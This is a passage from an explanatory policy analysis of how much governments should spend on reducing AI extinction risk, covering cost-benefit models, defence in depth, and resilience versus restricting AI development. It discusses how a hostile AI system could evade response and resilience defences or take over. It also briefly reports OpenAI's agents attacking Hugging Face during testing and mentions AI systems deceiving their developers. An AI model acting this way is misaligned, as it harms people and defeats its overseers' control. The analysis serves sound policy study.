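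The estimates from the 2022 forecasting tournament fall on both sides of this threshold. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, the AI experts' median (0.4% per decade) would justify spending about 6% of GDP a year under Jones's other baseline assumptions, while the superforecasters' median (0.05% per decade) would justify spending nothing.

To allow for this uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations, randomly choosing a risk between 0% and 2% and the share of it that spending could remove, from none to all. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP.

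The 8.1% figure is an average over 10 million simulations, and in each one the country knows the true values and chooses its budget accordingly. That average may not be the best choice for a minister who doesn't know the values. It also depends on the assumed spread of values. Jones treats a removable share of 90% as no less likely than one of 10%, and someone who expects most of the money to achieve nothing would reject that assumption.

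Jones's practical claims are more modest. In slides from August 2025, he called it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of US GDP, about $100 billion. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he said he could not give the exact figure, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

### The risk worth running for growth and longer lives

That work assumes AI will be developed and examines how much to spend on making it safer. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asked how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for AI's benefits.

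Suppose AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, the best policy is to use AI for 40 years and then stop. People would become 55 times richer, but the total risk of extinction would be one in three. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the best policy is to stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should not use AI at all under either assumption.

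Jones also considers a one-time gamble in return for permanently faster growth. With the more cautious view of income, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. Even infinite income raises it only to 7.1%, because very rich people gain little from more money. But if AI also halved the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%, the acceptable risk would rise to 29%. This is because extra years of life keep their value better than extra income does, and because in this model dying from AI is as bad for a person as dying from cancer.

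A minister could accept a risk on these grounds and still pay a lot to reduce it, so Jones's two papers are consistent. Other economists would accept less risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate that a planner acting for society should accept a one-off extinction risk only if it is below 0.28%. They also find that the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even a risk at the low end of expert opinion. However, that figure assumes the payment would eliminate the risk, which nobody is offering to do. Jones cautions that his earlier results are neither predictions nor prescriptions, according to Stanford GSB's *At What Point Do We Decide AI’s Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (2024).

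### The case without future generations

People who worry about extinction often point to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they give those future people no weight.

They consider a package of measures for the United States that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes prototype vaccines, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and research on AI safety. They assume that the package would reduce the chance of a disaster that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. The calculation then goes as follows:

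1. Such a disaster would kill at least five in nine people, so the package lowers each American's chance of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years and officials discount it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

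The package passes the test even though Shulman and Thornley chose cautious values for the price of a life and the discount rate. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive. If the package cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which they think is more realistic, and the other inputs are set less cautiously, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

This is a good argument for the whole package but a weaker one for its AI component. The itemised costs total about $320 billion, of which AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion. Most of the money goes on biosecurity, so a reader could accept the conclusion while thinking the AI spending achieves nothing.

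Counting future generations would strengthen the case, but Shulman and Thornley think it would justify too much. If the loss of all future people is overwhelmingly bad, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny cuts in the risk, and no democracy would keep such a policy for long. They also expect the extra spending to add little safety, because the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and later ones overlap with them. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an engineered outbreak and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance cuts the total risk by half a percentage point, and then halving the other cuts it by only another quarter of a point.

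They would still let the budget reflect what citizens are willing to pay to benefit the future. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a small group might survive a catastrophe and rebuild. The refuges would do little for most people alive today.

### The break-even cut

For the minister's own country, extinction would cost $600 trillion, so lowering p by 0.1 percentage points is worth $600 billion. She can also divide a measure's cost by $600 trillion to find the smallest cut in p that would justify the expense, even if the measure had no other benefits.

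| Cost | Cut in p needed to break even | Lowest p at which it pays, if it removes a tenth of p |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 60,000 | 0.017% |
| $100 billion (the partial hedge) | 1 in 6,000 | 0.17% |
| $600 billion (1% of GDP a year for ten years) | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| $3 trillion (restriction) | 1 in 200 | 5% |

The example assumes that the partial hedge doesn't reduce p. If it did, a cut of about 0.017 percentage points would justify the hedge's cost, even without its other benefits. If the benefit from that cut came after ten years and the minister discounted it by 7% a year, as in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, the cut would have to be twice as large, or about 1 in 3,000.

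The mathematician Timothy Gowers does a similar calculation in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), while explaining why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Jacob Tsimerman, co-author of the taxonomy of omnicidal futures, founded the institute. Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

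This is correct for a world of more than eight billion people, as long as 0.1% means 0.1 percentage points. If it meant a thousandth of an existing risk of 1%, the figure would be about 80,000 expected lives. In the invented country, a cut of 0.1 points saves 100,000 expected lives, worth the same $600 billion at $6 million each. It is uncertain whether mathematicians could achieve such a cut. Gowers offers it as a hypothetical, and says he doesn't know how worried to be about extinction.

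Gowers counts everyone in the world, while the minister counts only her own citizens, about one in eighty people. Her country would pay the full cost of a measure that protected everyone, so if every government reasoned as she does, together they would spend too little. Shulman and Thornley consider a $1 trillion measure that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could gain by sharing the cost.

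### Small risks and very large ones

The value of a statistical life comes from people's choices about smoke alarms and dangerous jobs. Those choices involve small risks to one person, and a critic might object that the same price doesn't obviously apply to a risk that everyone dies.

The $6 million figure applies reasonably well to the partial hedge, which costs each citizen $1,000 and breaks even if it lowers each citizen's chance of death by 1 in 6,000. People make similar choices when they buy safer cars. Restriction costs each citizen $30,000, half a year's GDP per person, and has to lower the chance of death by 1 in 200 to break even. That reduction is 50 times larger than the 1 in 10,000 that researchers usually ask about, and many people could not afford to pay for it at the same rate. The minister should therefore trust the $6 million figure less as the cost per citizen rises. Jones's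 model partly accounts for this by making lost income hurt more as people become poorer.

The price could also be too low. It reflects what people would pay for their own safety and leaves out what they might pay for their children to survive or for humanity to continue. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones acknowledges that he treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. Many people think extinction is worse, so they would accept less risk than his model suggests.

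Shulman and Thornley also try valuing each year of healthy life at $100,000, which is closer to the thresholds health economists use. Their 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk is then worth about $412 billion, slightly more than the package costs. At $50,000 a year, the package as a whole would have to cut the risk by more than 0.1 points to pass the test.

### What the money achieves

The more serious problem is that nobody has measured how much a given sum would reduce the risk. In the simplest version of his calculation, Jones assumes that 1% more spending would lower the risk by 0.01% of its value, and finds that a budget of about 1.8% of GDP is worthwhile. In his baseline, spending is about 27 times as effective by the same measure, which helps explain why the best budget is so much larger. He has no data to show which assumption is more accurate. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure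 of 0.1 percentage points with a plausible judgement that, in a large set of worlds like ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand.

The break-even calculation is a partial answer, because the minister only has to decide whether the true effect is above a threshold. She may not know whether a $3 trillion policy would cut p by one percentage point or five, but either would be enough. She can also reject an expensive proposal if its supporters cannot explain how it would cut p by enough to break even.

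The calculation is much less useful for small projects, because the threshold is too low to test. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists a $10 million grant for Tsimerman's institute. If every life in the world is worth $6 million, the grant breaks even if it cuts p by about one in five billion. The backers of almost any project could tell a good story about how it meets that threshold, and nobody could check whether it did. To choose between small projects, the minister needs evidence of more immediate results, such as whether a new test catches AI systems that deceive their developers.

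Some spending avoids the problem because it also protects against kinds of disaster that have happened before. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred roughly once a century, so lowering the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures they propose cost less than that, so they could pay for themselves even if p were zero.

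### Safety work that speeds up AI

Spending on safety could also increase the danger. A technique that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably makes it a better product, so its developer may release it sooner and have more money to invest in the next system.

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* raises the related worry that AI developers who value their own survival may still accept more risk than is best for humanity. Suppose a company will release a system only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is 2% or less, and its current system has a risk of 4%. If safety researchers halve that risk, the company will release the system. It would otherwise have waited, so their work raises the immediate risk from zero to 2%.

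The minister can allow for this by counting the net effect on p. If $100 billion of research lowered p by 0.03 points but the faster progress it caused raised p by 0.02 points, the net cut would be 0.01 points, less than the required 0.017. This is a reason to prefer research that is hard to turn into a more capable product. The concern doesn't apply to vaccines or spare grid equipment, which make society safer without making AI more profitable.

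### Lives lost to delay

Delaying AI could lose lives as well as money. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will eventually die, and a superintelligent system might find ways to prevent many of those deaths. Bostrom finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting if we count only existing people. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause "briefly before full deployment", according to the abstract on the blog Marginal Revolution.

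With the death rates in Jones's earlier paper, 1 million of the invented country's 100 million people die each year, and AI might save half of them. A one-year delay would then lead to 500,000 more deaths, a loss of $3 trillion at $6 million per life. The delay would have to lower p by half a percentage point to be worthwhile. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that AI would save these lives, a cut of 0.05 points would be enough. These figures probably overstate the loss, because most people who die in a given year are old and the $6 million is an average for everyone.

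Bostrom's calculation is deliberately narrow. He writes in the paper's online introduction that other important factors would affect which timing was best overall. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper worried that people would quote it to argue for speeding up AI, even though it sets aside almost all the moral and practical problems. At least one version of Jones's earlier model also supports some delay. An online post that extends the model, also called *The AI Dilemma*, originally contained a coding error. With the error corrected in August 2025, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

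The minister should include the losses from delaying AI in the price of restriction. Those losses have little bearing on the partial hedge, which doesn't slow AI down.

### What funders spend now

Current spending is far below any budget these economists recommend. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times column, cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI. That was about 0.03% of the $300 billion a year that Jones's research could justify for the United States.

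The estimate was probably too low. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety, security and building up the field, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026.

The funding in Manifund's list adds up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Many entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice. The list covers grant-makers, so it leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety staff. Even so, Jones's 1% of US GDP, about $310 billion a year, is nearly 170 times the 2026 total.

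Shulman and Thornley would infer from the low spending that cheap and effective measures remain. That seems likely, but the field's funding has tripled in a year, and it may be hard to use much more. For example, Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million in 2026, but the foundation has publicly named only three people on its AI resilience team. By 1 November it had not published a list of the grants it was finalising in June.

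Spread over ten years, the invented country's partial hedge would cost $10 billion a year, more than five times what all the funders on Manifund's list expect to give in 2026. AI safety researchers could hardly use that much money at once. Manufacturers of vaccines and grid equipment could expand more easily because they already have factories, trained staff and customers.

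## Test whether a partial hedge covers extinction

The minister's partial hedge would pay for things like vaccine plants and spare grid equipment. In the example so far, none of this changes p, the chance of extinction. That may be slightly too pessimistic, because a pandemic or a long power failure could be a step towards extinction. But if most of the danger comes from an AI system that people can't control, she could spend the whole $100 billion and barely reduce p.

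### What each measure covers

| Measure | How it works | Where it helps most | Effect on extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Companies that make DNA check orders and customers for signs of a dangerous pathogen | Serious harm and global catastrophe from engineered disease | Blocks some attackers who want a pandemic |
| Defence of hospitals and power grids | Testers find weaknesses, and staff keep a manual way of working | Serious harm from cyberattacks | Keeps some attacks from spreading |
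| Stockpiles | Protective equipment and medicines keep people alive once an outbreak has begun | Serious harm and global catastrophe | Makes survivors more likely after a pandemic |
| Incident reporting | Companies and users tell an agency what went wrong | Serious harm that would otherwise recur | Helps only if smaller failures come first |
| Safety research | Researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, and to notice when they don't | Serious harm from faulty systems | Could make a takeover less likely, by an unknown amount |
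| Limits on development | Governments stop or delay the most dangerous systems | Any harm that depends on those systems | Could make a takeover less likely, if the limits hold |

The hedge pays for screening, defence, stockpiles and incident reporting. It leaves out safety research and limits on development, the only measures here that could prevent an uncontrollable system from being built.

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why screening could work even if AI gives attackers expert advice. An attacker still has to buy materials, get access to specialised equipment and learn practical skills that are hard to pick up from a text. A company that refuses a suspicious order blocks the attack whether the instructions came from a chatbot or a library, but someone who can make DNA without ordering it avoids the check. Kapoor and Narayanan also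 want officials to track dangerous materials and to ask trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI, so that they find the gaps before attackers do.

For hospitals and power grids, much of the work is ordinary computer security. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, Brian Jackson (2026) also recommends that operators keep a way to run their systems without AI, even if it is slower and costs money to maintain. He wants data centres to be able to shut down one customer's AI system without cutting off everybody else's. That could help against a rogue system too, if people knew where it was running and it hadn't copied itself elsewhere.

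Incident reporting protects people only if a small failure comes before the fatal one and somebody reads the report and fixes the fault.

### Three layers of defence

Measures that look weak one at a time can do more together, because a disaster has to get past all of them. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the defences into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, and response stops it from becoming global. Resilience means that some people survive a global catastrophe and can rebuild. (Writers on AI policy usually give "resilience" a wider meaning, which includes response and some prevention.) An event causes extinction only if it gets past every layer, so the probability is:

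p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the event causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Suppose that, for an engineered pandemic, c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%. The chance of extinction by this route is then 0.1%. If screening lowers c to 8% and stockpiles lower g to 17.5%, these two modest improvements cut the chance by 30%, to 0.07%.

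Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare how many times each probability could be halved to decide where to spend more. Halving any one of them halves p, whatever that probability's starting value. A cut of one percentage point is a less reliable guide, because its effect depends on the other two probabilities. In the pandemic example, cutting c by one percentage point lowers p by 0.01 percentage points, while the same cut to e lowers it by 0.02.

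Splitting the budget is best when it is large and every layer has a fair chance of stopping the disaster. Suppose the first halving in any layer costs $10 billion and the second costs another $20 billion, because the cheapest improvements come first. With $30 billion, the minister could halve one probability twice and cut p to a quarter, or halve all three once and cut it to an eighth. With $10 billion, she can afford only one halving, so she would have to spend it all on one layer.

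She should also avoid spending on a layer that is almost bound to fail. If a large asteroid hit the Earth, hardly anything could keep the damage from becoming global, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food production rather than on response.

An AI system that kills people to stop them interfering with its goals could defeat both the response and resilience layers. Response may fail if the attack is very fast, stays hidden for a long time, or prevents people from cooperating. Resilience may fail because, unlike a virus, a deliberate attacker can search for survivors and anticipate their plans. Against a sufficiently capable system, g and e might both be close to 100%. In that case, p is almost equal to c, and nearly all the money should go to prevention.

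The formula treats disasters separately, but one disaster can weaken the defences against another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation, a collision between two planes on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there, and the congestion prevented the usual separation of planes. Similarly, two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither would alone.

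*Extinction of the human species* argues that a civilisation that handles survivable catastrophes well will have more resources and better institutions for facing an extinction-level threat. A partial hedge could plausibly help in this indirect way, but only if those institutions have time to act. A government also can't rely on a safe refuge. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of how well different regions could withstand global catastrophes, found none that was resilient against all of them. Even Australia, which did best, would need continued trade and international cooperation. The study covered catastrophes such as nuclear war, pandemics and large cyberattacks, but not a hostile AI system looking for survivors.

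### The case for many defences

Narayanan and Kapoor make the case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They doubt that anyone can build an AI model that can't be misused, because the harm often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A criminal and a marketing department may both ask for a persuasive email to an employee of a large company. Without knowing who is asking, the model must either refuse the marketers or help the criminal. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training are better defences because they work where the attack arrives, whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

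In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks the dangers of AI justify extraordinary regulation, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. They object that restriction relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls have one that is hard to get around, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. But the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and Kapoor and Narayanan think publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If somebody found a much cheaper way to train a model, a country that had relied on restriction would have little else to protect it.

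They draw on the history of computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds brought down major websites. The lasting solution was better browsers and operating systems, faster fixes, and rewards for people who reported flaws, rather than limits on who could use computers. Tools that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years. Defenders have benefited more than attackers, partly because they have better access to their own systems.

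This is good evidence that societies can adapt to new kinds of cyberattack, although Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the change was painful and that hospitals and power grids are now at real risk. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because people improved their defences by learning from attacks they had survived.

Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals would be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were negligible. Early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government would help with many problems. Releasing powerful models openly and encouraging competition between developers would give defenders better tools, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that both might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would therefore go ahead with these two more cautiously and be ready to change course.

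Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that drastic restriction could increase the risk. If only a few companies are allowed to build advanced AI, many services will depend on the same models, and one flaw could affect them all. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Restriction could also deprive defenders of good tools while determined attackers train their own. And it could leave only researchers at a few companies with the access needed to study the safety of the most advanced systems.

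How serious these dangers are depends on the restriction. A licence that only three companies could obtain would concentrate the market, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear. A halt that applied to everyone would concentrate it less, and defenders could keep the tools they already had. The minister should weigh these dangers, but Narayanan and Kapoor haven't shown that the dangers outweigh the benefit of stopping an uncontrollable system.

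In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that training the best AI system keeps getting more expensive, but matching a given level of ability quickly gets cheaper once somebody has reached it. She writes that it often takes only a couple of years for a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster to run on a high-end gaming chip.

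Suppose a model that could help a novice attack a power grid costs $1 billion to train, and the cost of matching it falls by 90% a year. After three years, matching it costs $1 million. A government then has to watch thousands of organisations instead of a handful of companies, and its controls become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the delay before an ability spreads. Tests on the best models show what criminals will soon be able to do, and governments can use the time to protect infrastructure, stockpile equipment and develop medicines that work against many pathogens. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, such as delaying the open release of a new model, but she objects to trying to stop an ability from ever spreading.

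She doesn't extend this argument to AI takeover. People have long experience of adapting to criminals with new weapons, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. Controls on the largest systems are also more practical, because training them may take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. She doubts that adaptation would be enough even against misuse if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years.

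Jackson recommends resilience as a hedge against uncertainty about the future. He expects AI accidents to be unavoidable because companies are connecting unpredictable systems to already complicated networks where faults spread quickly. A country that handles these accidents well could overtake one that developed advanced AI first. Suppose AI brings each of two countries $100 billion a year in benefits and $90 billion in accident costs. If one country cuts its accident costs by 5%, its net gain rises from $10 billion to $14.5 billion.

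Jackson sets human extinction aside to study less extreme futures, but he warns that this is no reason to ignore it. Neither he nor Toner claims that resilience would stop a takeover.

Narayanan and Kapoor think stronger infrastructure would protect people from a disobedient AI system as well as from criminals. They also expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and to shut it down if it misbehaves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, which is a problem for this second argument. But OpenAI did tighten its controls afterwards, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

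### The case that only stopping helps

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement that a superintelligent system built with methods like today's will kill everyone. They think people would not get the chance to tighten controls on it. They write in *Will there be warning shots?* that humanity has essentially lost once a rogue superintelligence exists. A better-defended power grid might only change which method the system used.

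Yudkowsky and Soares expect technical safeguards to fail for similar reasons. Yudkowsky thinks no safety tool will matter once AI passes a certain level of capability, according to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, he and Soares add that kill switches in computer chips and plans for shutting down data centres would not solve the problem on their own, since a kill switch is useful only if somebody knows when to use it.

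Waiting for a clear sign of danger is risky on this view, because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before people can't stop it. Any disaster that served as a warning would almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon that kills a large part of the population. AI companies might respond that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* examines possible warnings from pandemics, military AI and cyberattacks, and similarly concludes that there may never be a warning that leads to an adequate response.

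Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to control advanced AI chips and ban research that could lead to superintelligence. Yudkowsky described a full stop in an earlier article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. Governments would shut down the large computing clusters and training runs, cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and lower the cap as training methods become more efficient.

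This argument depends on several assumptions. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, Kraus (2025) asks how hard it is to make an AI system share human goals, whether a superhuman system would win a conflict with people, and what will happen before the first such system arrives. For example, AI developers may be able to control stronger systems if they learn enough from weaker ones.

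Someone in the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects to relying entirely on a halt and would rather try many measures at once. They say they know nobody who both puts the risk at 10% and thinks only a global moratorium could lower it. But the minister doesn't have to choose between those positions, because on the example's original figures, restriction is better than the hedge at a 10% risk even if other measures would help a little.

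### Warning, speed and capability

The two sides are partly arguing about different systems. Each side's policy makes sense under certain conditions.

| | Resilience can work if | Only stopping helps if |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Smaller failures come first, and people understand them | The first clear sign comes from a system that people can no longer stop |
| Speed | Defenders can prepare before a dangerous ability spreads | A system becomes far stronger before institutions can react |
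| Capability | The attacker has weaknesses and still depends on people | The attacker can get around every defence and manage without people |

Speed is the easiest of these to examine. Suppose hospitals need 24 months to replace their vulnerable software, and freely available models are six months behind the best ones. If hospitals start only when the best model becomes dangerous, criminals will have an equally dangerous model for 18 months before the work is finished. Resilience then depends on forecasting the danger 18 months in advance, or on restrictions that delay its spread by another 18 months.

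Many possible AI attackers would be dangerous but limited enough that partial measures could decide whether people win. Such a system might be better than any human hacker and still need people to run power stations and replace broken machines. Manual controls on the grid could then keep hospitals open while engineers shut the AI down. Partial measures would help very little against a system that had its own factories and could foresee everything its opponents might do.

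Narayanan and Kapoor's conditions probably hold for most criminals using AI today. But to rely on resilience against extinction, the minister would have to believe that people will always notice a dangerous system while they can still stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares have to assume instead that no amount of preparation would let people stop the first system that seriously tries to kill them. Nobody has good evidence for either assumption, because no system of that kind exists yet.

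A ban on dangerous AI would work only if governments could detect secret training in other countries and act before it succeeded. If the ban only delayed dangerous AI by five years, people would still need defences afterwards, and the value of the delay would depend partly on how they used the time.

### The coverage sum

The minister can estimate how much of p the hedge removes by multiplying each route's share of the extinction risk by the fraction of that route's risk the hedge eliminates, then adding the results. The figures below are invented. The 30% for pandemics matches the earlier example, in which screening and stockpiles each provided part of the protection.

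| Route to extinction | Share of the risk | Part the hedge removes | Reduction in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Attacks on infrastructure | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Takeover by a superior AI system | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 8% |

The hedge removes 8% of the extinction risk. At p = 1%, it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.08 percentage points, a reduction worth $480 billion. That is nearly five times what the hedge costs, before counting its benefits in survivable disasters.

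The hedge is still a poor substitute for restriction. Its expected loss, in trillions of dollars, falls from 0.3 + 600p to 0.3 + 552p. If restriction still halves p, its expected loss remains 3.2 + 300p, so the threshold above which restriction is better rises only from about 0.97% to about 1.15%. An adviser who thinks p is 3% would recommend restriction in either case.

Different assumptions about the routes change the result, but the hedge has to be extremely effective to change it much.

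| Assumption | Share of p the hedge removes | Restriction is better if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 8% | 1.15% |
| Takeover is 90% of the risk, and the other routes are 5% each | 2% | 1.01% |
| Pandemics are 60% of the risk, and the other routes are 20% each | 20% | 1.61% |
| Original shares, but the hedge eliminates pandemics and infrastructure attacks as routes to extinction | 40% | 4.83% |

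The hedge can remove at most the share of the risk that comes from the routes it affects. Someone who thinks nearly all of the risk comes from takeover, which the hedge doesn't affect, will therefore expect it to do almost nothing to prevent extinction, however well its preparations work.

Doubts about restriction could matter more than the quality of the hedge. If restriction halves the risk of takeover but doesn't affect the other two routes, it cuts p by 30% instead of 50%. It is then better than a hedge that cuts p by 8% only if p is above about 2.2%. If restriction also makes the other routes 25% more dangerous because defenders lose useful AI tools, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear, the net cut in p is 20% and the threshold rises to about 4%. If restriction made those routes more than 55% more dangerous, the hedge would be better at every value of p.

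### Planning for the futures in which preparation matters

People who expect AI to kill everyone sometimes still prepare for smaller disasters, and this can be sensible. A stockpile of masks is unnecessary if nothing goes badly wrong, and useless if everyone dies despite it. The masks help only in cases between these two, so a minister choosing between masks and spare electrical transformers should compare how much each would help in those cases.

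This reasoning is misleading if she forgets how likely those futures are. Suppose an adviser gives extinction a 50% chance, a survivable disaster 10% and neither 40%. Suppose also that the hedge has no effect on extinction but saves $1 trillion in the survivable disaster. Its expected benefit is then $0.1 trillion, which equals its cost. If he ignored the futures that end in extinction, the survivable disaster would have a 20% chance, and the hedge would seem to be worth twice its cost. But the country pays for the hedge in every future, including those in which everyone dies before benefiting from it.

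A more serious mistake is to treat the probability of extinction as fixed. A stockpile may be useless once a hostile system has taken over, but safety research or restriction might have prevented the takeover. Ignoring the futures that end in extinction is fair when choosing between two kinds of stockpile, since neither changes how likely those futures are. But ignoring them when choosing between a stockpile and a limit on AI development leaves out the main reason for the limit.

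Slightly reducing a large risk can also lower the total as much as greatly reducing a small one. With the shares in the coverage sum, safety research that removed a tenth of the takeover risk would cut the total by 6%, as much as all of the hedge's work on pandemics. A minister who had assumed that nothing could reduce the takeover risk would not have looked into the cost of that research.

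## Decide what to do now and what to hold ready

The minister could also buy the partial hedge now, prepare the laws and staff that a restriction would need, and impose the restriction only if new evidence shows that the danger is high. If extinction turned out to be very unlikely, she would avoid the $3 trillion cost of restriction. But if the danger was high and the evidence came too late, she would have only the hedge, which does little against a hostile AI system.

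### Option value and irreversible choices

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. Suppose a family wants to buy a house but worries about its foundations. They pay the seller $2,000 to hold the house for a month while a surveyor inspects it. If the foundations are sound, they buy the house and have lost only the $2,000. Otherwise, they have avoided a ruinous purchase. The payment makes sense only if the surveyor can report within the month and the family would walk away after a bad report.

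Cass Sunstein, the law professor who thinks officials should rarely use maximin, applied this idea to regulation in 2005. He proposed that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should be willing to pay for an option to prevent it later. This principle fits extinction well because extinction is permanent.

The principle doesn't settle what the minister should do, though. She can wait and keep the option of restricting AI later, or restrict it now and keep the option of developing it later, when researchers may understand it better. Either option could disappear before she uses it.

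*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a pause in AI development would be very hard to reverse. On this view, fast progress depends on heavy investment that would not easily return once investors lost confidence, so a pause would probably turn into a long slump. The writer thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. The predicted slump is a guess about investors, and it might not last forever, since the writer expects computing to keep improving. But even a temporary slump would cause some permanent losses, such as the deaths of people waiting for a cure.

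Both sides involve irreversible loss, but not to the same degree. People who survive a bad policy can repeal it or revive an industry, even if it takes decades. The minister should count the lasting part of each loss at its full size, then weigh it by its probability.

### Preparing to regulate

The fullest case for preparing to regulate AI without yet restricting it comes from Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, presented their strategy in his newsletter as a "third way" between regulating and not regulating (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*). It rests on four assumptions:

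1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop "transformative" AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
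4. Governments need years to build the ability to oversee it, so they can't wait until it exists.

In a preview of the essay, Winter and Bullock listed a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The published version leaves it out, which improves the argument because someone who expects extinction can accept the other four. However, the strategy also requires enough time to act once the danger becomes clear, and that assumption is on neither list.

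The main measures are as follows.

| Measure | What the government gains | Burden on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and reporting duties | Published safety plans, and confidential details that companies send to an agency | Small, if agencies protect trade secrets |
| Audits | Outside confirmation that a company's plan is adequate and that the company follows it | Somewhat larger |
| Whistleblower protection | Warnings from employees, even when no company has broken a law | Some extra lawsuits |
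| Testing capacity | Its own evidence about new models, and staff who know how to test them | Access for the testers |
| Security of model weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a model) | Confidence that a dangerous model stays where the government can control it | Depends on the standard, which would be voluntary |
| Hiring | Experts already in place when a crisis begins | None |

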